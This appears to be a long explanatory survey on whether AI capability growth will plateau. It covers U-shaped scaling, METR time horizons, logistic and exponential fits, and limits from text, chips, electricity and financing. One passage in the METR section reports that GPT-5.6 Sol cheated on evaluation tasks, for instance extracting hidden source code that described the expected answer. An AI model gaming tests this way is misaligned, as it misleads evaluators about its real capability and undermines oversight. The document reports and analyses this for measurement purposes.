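On some tasks, models get worse as they grow and then improve again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. For example, larger models did worse on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. One possible explanation is that medium-sized models can pick up a misleading pattern but can't yet do the real task. A small model misses the pattern and guesses, a larger one judges each bet by its outcome and does worse than guessing, and a still larger one works out the expected value.

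Training techniques can show the same reversal. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved a model trained with about 10²³ FLOP. Other researchers soon got similar benefits with an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design, so the technique did not inherently require a very large model.

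TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully, is a weaker example. Larger GPT-3 models were more likely to repeat human falsehoods, while DeepMind's largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, did much better than chance. But the models came from different families, and Gopher's score came from a multiple-choice version of the test.

Averaging across runs can also create a U-shape. In a counting task that Zhao and colleagues studied, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size, even though the successful runs kept improving. If, for example, 60% of runs succeed at one size with 80% accuracy and the rest score zero, the average is 48%. If only 40% succeed at the next size, with 90% accuracy, the average drops to 36%.

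Falling scores don't always recover, but someone who sees only the decline can't tell whether it is permanent.

### What a flat score shows about a ceiling

If the largest model still does no better than chance on a task, scaling might never produce the ability, or the next increase in compute might be enough. A chance-level score is consistent with both possibilities, so it does little to distinguish them.

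For example, a forecaster might start 50% confident that an ability will never appear. If it does appear, she thinks it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten tenfold increases in compute. If the ability doesn't appear after one increase, her confidence that it never will should rise to 53%, and after five to 67%. The chance that it arrives with the next increase also rises, from 5% at the start to almost 7% after five failures. A failure would be stronger evidence that the ability will never appear if she had expected it to arrive soon.

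One model that reliably beats chance on a task is enough to prove that the method can do it to some extent, but failures at every scale tried so far can't prove that the method never will. For example, GPT-3's and Chinchilla's results on Word in Context looked like evidence of a limit until PaLM scored above chance.

Past jumps in ability don't prove that a particular new one will happen. Wei and colleagues compiled their list from abilities that had already appeared, while dozens of BIG-Bench tasks remained at chance even for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Wei and colleagues say that some abilities may never emerge, for instance because the tasks are too unlike the training data, and that developers may reach hardware limits before other abilities emerge. An ability could also emerge and then level off before it becomes useful. We can't predict from GPT-3's sudden improvement at addition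 whether a later model will learn to play chess well, or how much compute that would take.

A flat score is better evidence of a limit if more sensitive checks also find no progress. A developer can use thousands of questions instead of a hundred, measure the probability of the correct answer at each step, repeat smaller runs with different seeds, and fine-tune the model on the task. If none of these checks shows improvement, the ability probably won't appear in a run only slightly larger. It could still appear in a run 100 times larger, because on Du and colleagues' exam questions even the probability of the correct answer did not improve until the loss reached its threshold.

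## Fitting a plateau to capability over time

Forecasts based on compute or loss become unreliable when developers change how they train their models. Some forecasters instead plot what the best models can do against their release dates. If the points level off, a curve fitted to them might show where the gains will end. Most of the debate about this approach concerns METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

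METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organisation updates with new measurements, describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. An AI agent attempts each task in six separate runs, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

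If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These success rates form an S-curve when plotted against task length on a logarithmic scale, but the curve describes one agent on tasks of different lengths, not progress over time.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. It is also an average over uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

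The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that they are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a very small, biased sample. METR accepts part of this, reporting that agents do worse on messier tasks and that a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project.

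### The series and where it becomes unreliable

Most of the figures in the table come from Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last two rows come from later measurements.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
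| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Added to METR's page in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable estimate |

To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which is why the upper end of its interval is so high. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. METR warns that its measurements above that length are unreliable.

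GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same setup. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports three estimates of the model's horizon: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if runs with cheating are excluded. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

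When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it used five other tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. If horizons had levelled off at 20 hours in the summer of 2026, METR could hardly have detected it with its set of tasks.

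### A logistic curve through 15 models

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection, where growth starts to slow, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but the inflection in that fit was far in the future.

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling is twice the curve's height on that date. Two of the models are enough to estimate it. o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes six months before the inflection, and GPT-5 had a horizon of about 137 minutes two months after it. The logistic curve through both points has a height of about 110 minutes at the inflection on 6 June 2025, so it levels off at about 220 minutes, or a little over three and a half hours. The full fit uses all 15 models, so its ceiling will differ somewhat.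 It can't be far above four and a half hours, though, because the curve has to be lower in June than in August, when GPT-5 reached 137 minutes.

Later models passed this ceiling almost at once. METR measured them on a newer set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to about 3 hours, so a fair comparison also raises the ceiling, to about 4.8 hours. Opus 4.6, released the same month as the preprint, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5 hours, is above the ceiling. Mythos Preview's horizon is more than three times the ceiling. Seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had already added Claude Opus 4.5 to its page, with an estimated horizon of just under five hours, but the model is not among the 15.

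The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives the longest horizons the most weight. The curve through o1 and GPT-5 gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 0.3 minutes, but METR's figure is 4. This factor-of-13 error adds only 14 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10% error on GPT-5 would add 188. METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. On that measure, the GPT-4 error would count about 600 times as much as the GPT-5 error. The logistic fit therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise by similar numbers of minutes.

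METR's choice also has a drawback. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds counts as much as the newest model's, so a recent slowdown would barely change the fit. A forecaster looking for an early sign of a plateau has some reason to give recent models more weight, but the conclusion then depends on very few measurements, and in this case the next measurements contradicted it.

### Base ability multiplied by reasoning ability

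Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for a plateau. They suggest that the abilities models get from pretraining were levelling off when developers introduced reasoning training, which kept overall progress going for a while. Their second model multiplies the two:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In the model, base and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

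The product of several logistic curves can look like a long exponential. Suppose two technologies each grow tenfold a year before their inflections. While both are growing, their product grows a hundredfold a year. When the older one levels off, the product still grows tenfold a year, and it stops growing once both have levelled off. A third technology would extend the growth. The forecast therefore depends on how many technologies there will be, which the past horizons can't show.

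Ge and colleagues write that progress will plateau unless there are significant breakthroughs, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge how likely another breakthrough as large as reasoning is. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either outcome. They also acknowledge that they tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them, that their models have more adjustable constants than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the two abilities multiply.

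These caveats make the paper a fair challenge to anyone who treats the exponential as settled, but they also make its forecast hard to test. The paper doesn't define a breakthrough in measurable terms, so if horizons keep rising, a defender can say that one must have happened.

Indirect evidence counts against the claim that base ability levelled off. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to measure what models can do without first writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. A logistic curve can't double again after its inflection point. But these tasks differ from METR's, and reasoning training may also improve models' answers when they don't write out their reasoning.

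### Curves that agree now and diverge later

METR rejects logistic fits because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. The table illustrates this with three invented curves that start at a horizon of 0.1 hours and at first double every four months. Two are logistic, and the third grows exponentially until it reaches 50 hours and then stops.

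| Months | Logistic, ceiling of 100 hours | Logistic, ceiling of 10,000 hours | Sudden stop at 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 24 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 36 | 34 | 51 | 50 |
| 48 | 80 | 394 | 50 |
| 60 | 97 | 2,468 | 50 |

After two years, the logistic curves differ by about 6%, even though one ceiling is 100 times the other. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, which is much wider than that gap. The curve that stops suddenly is even harder to detect, because it matches a pure exponential exactly until the month growth stops.

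Sandberg and colleagues built S-shaped curves showing that even perfect early measurements can fail to determine the ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* (Armstrong, 2021) explains that whatever will eventually slow the growth may have had no effect yet. For example, the first people to buy a new product may be enthusiasts who behave differently from everyone else, in which case their purchases don't show when the wider public will lose interest.

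Armstrong suggests estimating the ceiling from information other than the curve itself. An epidemic can't infect more people than the population contains, so a forecaster knows an upper limit from the first day, even if the turning point is hard to predict. Time horizons have no equivalent of a population, so a forecaster would have to estimate any limit from knowledge of what produces the gains, such as how much longer developers can keep increasing compute.

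Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested four shapes for ability over time on METR's actual results, and all four fitted about equally well. He treated the tasks like exam questions, where each model has an ability and each task a difficulty. Longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty. The table shows when models would reach a 50% chance of success under each shape, on tasks that take a person one month or 125 years, with 95% intervals.

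| Shape of ability over time | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizons) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
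| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval assumes its shape is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which shape to use. Moss adds that the intervals are too narrow even if the shape is correct, because he treated the human times as exact. A METR researcher replied that the straight line or a slightly curved power law would fit better if the data included models going back to 2019. Moss repeated the analysis with the older models, and the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

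A plateau would have to show up on the longest tasks, but a statistician who works with METR wrote in the same discussion that people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest. The lengths of the others are estimates. He recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

### The same doubts about exponential growth

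If the data can't establish a ceiling, they can't rule one out either. A business decision can end a trend that has shown no sign of leveling off, as happened with processor clock speeds. Developers could likewise stop pursuing longer tasks if customers stopped paying for them.

The exponential forecasts have also been wrong, because they were too low. METR originally estimated that horizons double every seven months. At that rate, GPT-5's 3 hours would have grown to about 7 hours by May 2026, when METR reported at least 16 for Mythos Preview. Moss puts the doubling time in the newer data at 4.3 months. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reasoning training takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. This forecast is based on a cause that someone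 can check, but it predicts slower growth rather than a ceiling.

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) puts the fit by Ge and colleagues at the top of a list of premature plateau forecasts. The list also includes official projections that solar power installations would level off and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise, both repeated for years while the trends continued. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but argues that it needn't end at the moment someone analyses it.

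The list shows that experts can keep predicting a plateau too early, but it contains only forecasts that failed. To know how often such forecasts are wrong, we would also need the correct ones, as well as forecasts of continued growth that failed because of a plateau. Alexander himself mentions the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then levelled off because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

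Alexander recommends Lindy's law to someone who doesn't know what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more years is T/(T + s). If we date the growth in AI from 2019, T is seven, so the chance that the growth ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%.

The rule is a sensible correction to the idea that a plateau must be close, but its result depends on the starting date. The faster growth in horizons began around 2024. Counting from then, T is two years, and the chance that this faster trend ends within another two years is 50%. The trend could also end because growth speeds up, not only because it plateaus. The rule doesn't give much support to long extrapolations either. Moss's straight line reaches 125-year tasks in mid-2032, about six years after Alexander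 wrote. Even with the 2019 starting date, the chance that the trend lasts that long is only 54%.

### What the units measure

A plateau means that improvements are shrinking, so a forecaster needs a scale for comparing their sizes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. That increase of 426 minutes was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was 1.3 doublings, fewer than between GPT-4 and o1. Neither scale is the true measure of ability, and a curve can level off on one while rising steadily on the other.

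Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that doublings of the time horizon aren't equal either. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its length. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

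Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method did, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two methods nearly agree, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Today's tasks go up to about 30 hours, and they warn that if difficulty rises more steeply with task length beyond that point, horizons could appear to level off while the models improve as fast as before. If the rise flattens again, a small improvement could produce a huge jump in the horizon.

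The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures capability from scores on many benchmarks rather than from how long tasks take humans. It combines the scores using a method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It finds the values of C, D and a that best match all the scores.

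The size of a step on the index depends on this formula. If a is 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%, so raising a score from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as raising it from 73% to 88%. That equivalence is an assumption, and a differently shaped curve could fit the scores equally well but give different distances between models. The order of the models is more reliable, but identifying a plateau requires knowing the distances.

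With that reservation, the index shows no plateau so far. Scores rose 20 points in under 14 months, from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 150 for GPT-5. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166, which is 16 points more than GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. The difference between 20 and 16 is too small to show a slowdown, since choosing other models as endpoints could change it. Progress also varies by subject. Astra holds the record in mathematics with 170 points but scores 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

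### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests eight kinds of curve on later results, which is a better test than checking a curve against the data used to fit it. It fits each curve to the results available up to a certain date, measures how well the curve predicts the next six months, then moves the date forward and repeats. It does this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code.

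The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across them, two straight lines fit the data best, one for models with reasoning training and one for models without it. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training because a computer can check the answers.

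Some of the acceleration could come from the tests. Many new benchmarks in mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as the reasoning models, which do especially well on them. METR's task set also combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up when models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. The measures that show an acceleration in 2024 may therefore share a flaw.

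Epoch AI's test also can't find a plateau, because none of its eight curves has a ceiling, and the slowest is a straight line. Epoch AI compared steady growth with faster growth, while Ge and colleagues argued mainly for curves that level off, so neither result settles the dispute alone. Adding a logistic curve to Epoch AI's test would help, although a curve could predict the next six months well and still have the wrong ceiling.

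Public models may also give an incomplete picture. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR examined Anthropic's own test scores, including those of three unreleased models better than any public one. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. If developers wait longer to release their best models, public results could level off while progress inside the companies continues.

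## Limits on compute, data, power and money

Forecasters who can't find a ceiling in past scores can instead estimate the future supply of the text, chips, electricity and money needed to train models. This gives the most concrete kind of forecast of when gains will stop, in which an input runs out by a certain date.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of how much text is available comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later revised). It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

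Villalobos and colleagues then adjust this figure for quality and repetition. They estimate that 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to help a model, and they treat training on the same text several times as equivalent to having 3 to 5 times as much. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

In 2024 the largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and they had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in about four years. The median estimate is that developers will use up the stock of text in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. The largest training run would then take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The text would run out about a year earlier if developers train smaller models on more of it to make them cheaper to run.

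Demand grows so fast that the range of dates is narrow, even though the estimate of the raw stock spans a factor of 16. Finding ten times as much text would delay the date by only about two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding social media posts and private messages would delay it by about a year and a half, and they doubt that developers could use most of that text.

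*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier version of the forecast as predicting that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. That version defined "high-quality" too narrowly, since researchers have since found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated sources can. The 2028 forecast is hard to check. Stanford HAI reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the figures for several of their largest models. Some prominent researchers already say that the good text is used up.

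Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to find other sources of data or get more out of the same text once new text runs out, and don't predict that AI progress will end at that point.

### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much language models learn from repeated text. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them on the same text hundreds of times. A model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion.

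They replace the number of training tokens in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant they estimate at about 15. The table shows what the formula implies.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of new text | Average value of a repeated token |
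|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 times the original | 91% of a new one |
| 16 | 10.5 times | 63% |
| 40 | 14.9 times | 36% |
| 100 | 16.0 times | 15% |

Repeating training text at first helps almost as much as adding new text, but further repetition soon stops helping. However often a developer repeats the text, the benefit never exceeds that of having 16 times as much unique text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that repeated text can lose value faster than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts. They compared each model trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained once on new text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% of new text. But for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about five passes, while the formula predicts about 25. About a quarter of the comparable runs ended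 with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text would have given, which the formula doesn't allow for.

Chai and Xiong's results imply a limit on how much compute is useful for a fixed amount of text. With 500 million different tokens, their fitted model gives the lowest loss for a network of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes over the text. A larger network or more passes makes the loss worse. That training run uses about 40 times as much compute as the ideal single pass over the same text. If the same ratio held for the largest models, a developer whose compute grew fourfold a year would go from the ideal single pass to the limit in under three years. Nobody has tested whether the ratio holds at that scale, and the largest model in this part of the study had only 361 million parameters.

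The limit also depends on the training method. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the loss rise too, and expected that regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely, could prevent it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) supports this expectation, reporting that the loss kept falling as models grew when regularisation was suitable. Combining the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. With unlimited compute, the full method should match the baseline with about a fifth of the text. These experiments used only 200 million tokens, but the fitted scaling laws predict a similar saving for larger datasets.

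### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text, known as synthetic data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested this by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some learned from web pages, some from web pages rephrased by another model, and some from "textbooks" written by a model.

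Training only on rephrased pages was no faster than training on the original web pages, and training only on textbooks was worse. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. However, the web text was unfiltered, and a good filter might have provided some of the same gain. The fitted curves suggest that a high share of synthetic text works less well for larger models.

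*It's All Training* (2026) describes a more extreme attempt, in which researchers turned about 80 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with about 600 million parameters trained on the result beat the same design trained on web documents or Wikipedia by 11 to 17 points, but it did much worse than a comparable Alibaba model on tests that depend on broad knowledge. The 80 billion tokens also contain information that the original articles lacked, because the models that generated them had been trained on far larger collections of text.

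The main theoretical worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output get worse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes an earlier result, strong model collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data causes an error that more data can't remove. Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rephrased text, but mixtures that included textbooks showed some of the predicted pattern. They studied only one round of training, while the worry is greatest when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. Models are also producing more of the text on the web. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that AI has written more than half of new online content since January 2025.

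According to Stanford HAI, there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pretraining. The evidence is stronger in mathematics and programming, where developers can automatically discard wrong answers. A shortage of human text would therefore slow gains in some subjects much more than in others.

### Chips and electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It examined data, electricity, chip production and the "latency wall", a limit on speed that comes from unavoidable delays in the calculations. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Electricity would be the first limit, followed by chip production, which would allow between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP if it were the only limit.

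The chip forecast looks sound so far. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 equalled that of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about 11 months. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold in a year. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by 46, and the run would then need about 2% of the world's AI chips for a year. Even if capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, the run would need just under a fifth.

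Electricity is a tighter constraint. Stanford HAI estimates AI data centres' power capacity by multiplying the rated power of the chips sold by about 2.5 to cover cooling and other equipment. By this measure, capacity rose from 13.5 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 29.6 a year later, close to the peak demand of New York state. Another four years of growth at that rate would take it to almost 700 gigawatts, more than 20 times New York's peak. More efficient chips would lower that figure, but growth probably can't continue at this pace through 2029. A power shortage would slow the industry as a whole, but a developer could still do one very large training run if it could bring enough chips together.

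Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant.

AI developers' compute can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would go from a quarter of the total to all of it in a little over three years, so their growth would have to slow before then.

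Developers have also increased training compute by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a shorter run started later could use better hardware and algorithms, and it expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in compute would fall from fourfold to about 2.9-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

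### Money and waiting time

Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April 2026 that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure and related costs that year, and that this still wouldn't buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell assets or draw on savings.

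Companies can keep increasing their spending on compute for some time if lenders expect to be repaid. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's plans and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, its annual spending would rise from $40 billion to $640 billion in late 2028 and more than $2.5 trillion in late 2029, over twice what the whole industry now invests in a year. Anthropic's spending growth will almost certainly slow before then.

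Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that compute scaling will slow gradually. Investors who are unsure of the returns will fund one step, see what the product earns, and decide on the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each step takes longer than the last. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow 3 to 4 times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that pace, scaling that once took six years would take 20 to 25 years.

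Epoch AI is more optimistic and thinks growth can continue to 2030. Its report *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. Investor sentiment is the hardest of these to forecast, because it depends partly on whether AI keeps improving.

### What slower compute would do to progress

To turn a compute forecast into a capability forecast, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the growth of METR's time horizons. The model has five steps:

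1. The horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the quality of the algorithms A.
2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. The rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. The constant β measures how much harder new ideas get to find, and λ measures the return on extra experiments.
3. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
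4. Training compute and experimental compute grow together, so effective compute grows in proportion to total research compute.
5. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. This implies that the horizon is a power of effective compute, and so its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

Their estimates are about 0.95 for λ/β and about 0.454 for the power. If research compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms improve about 3.7-fold and effective compute grows about 15-fold. Raising 15 to the power of 0.454 gives 3.4, so the horizon grows 3.4-fold a year, or doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend.

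The recent trend is faster, with a doubling roughly every four months. If research compute went from doubling every six months to doubling every twelve, its growth rate would halve, and under the model the horizon would double every eight months. The horizon would then take 27 months to grow from 16 hours to tasks that take a person a month (about 167 hours), compared with 13.5 months without the slowdown. Tasks that take a person a year would be delayed by about 28 months. The delay is greater for longer tasks because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate.

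Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. They predict that AI will reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

### How far to trust the model

The model predicts that, with fixed algorithms, horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for how each model divided its compute between size and training text.

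The lines bent slightly downwards at the top, which would mean diminishing returns. When the researchers allowed for the bend, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a small difference in how the lines are fitted to two families of older models. Most of the horizons were also estimates from other benchmarks, and METR's direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than usual.

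A larger uncertainty is the assumption that only compute limits research. When Whitfill and colleagues also included human researchers, whose numbers grow 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slowed the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. They acknowledge that their model excludes the possibility of AI systems doing the research themselves and so speeding it up without more chips. Forethought was not convinced by the argument that a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI-run research (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025). If AI-run research works as well as Forethought expects, slower growth in compute would matter much less.

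The recent record also fits the model poorly. Horizon growth has sped up since 2024, while growth in new computing capacity has slowed. This doesn't refute the model, because world capacity isn't the same as one developer's research budget. But inferring a power law from past growth required both rates to be constant. Reasoning training probably provided extra gains that the model doesn't represent. Another new method could also add gains, and those from reasoning training could run out before compute growth slows.

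### How capable AI would be when growth slows

Several of these limits point to slower growth in compute between about 2027 and 2030. That is a reasonable basis for forecasting slower progress, especially if the next increase in scale needs more power and capital than anyone can supply in time, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon keeps growing as long as research compute does.

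The same forecast is of little use for predicting what AI will be able to do when the slowdown starts. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026. If compute growth slows in January 2028, a seven-month doubling time until then would give a horizon of about 116 hours, or three weeks of work. A four-month doubling time would give 512 hours, or about three months. Uncertainty about the date matters even more. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon at the start of the slowdown would be 64 times as long if the slowdown came in January 2029 rather than January 2027.

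## Scaling by reasoning training, longer thinking and AI-run research

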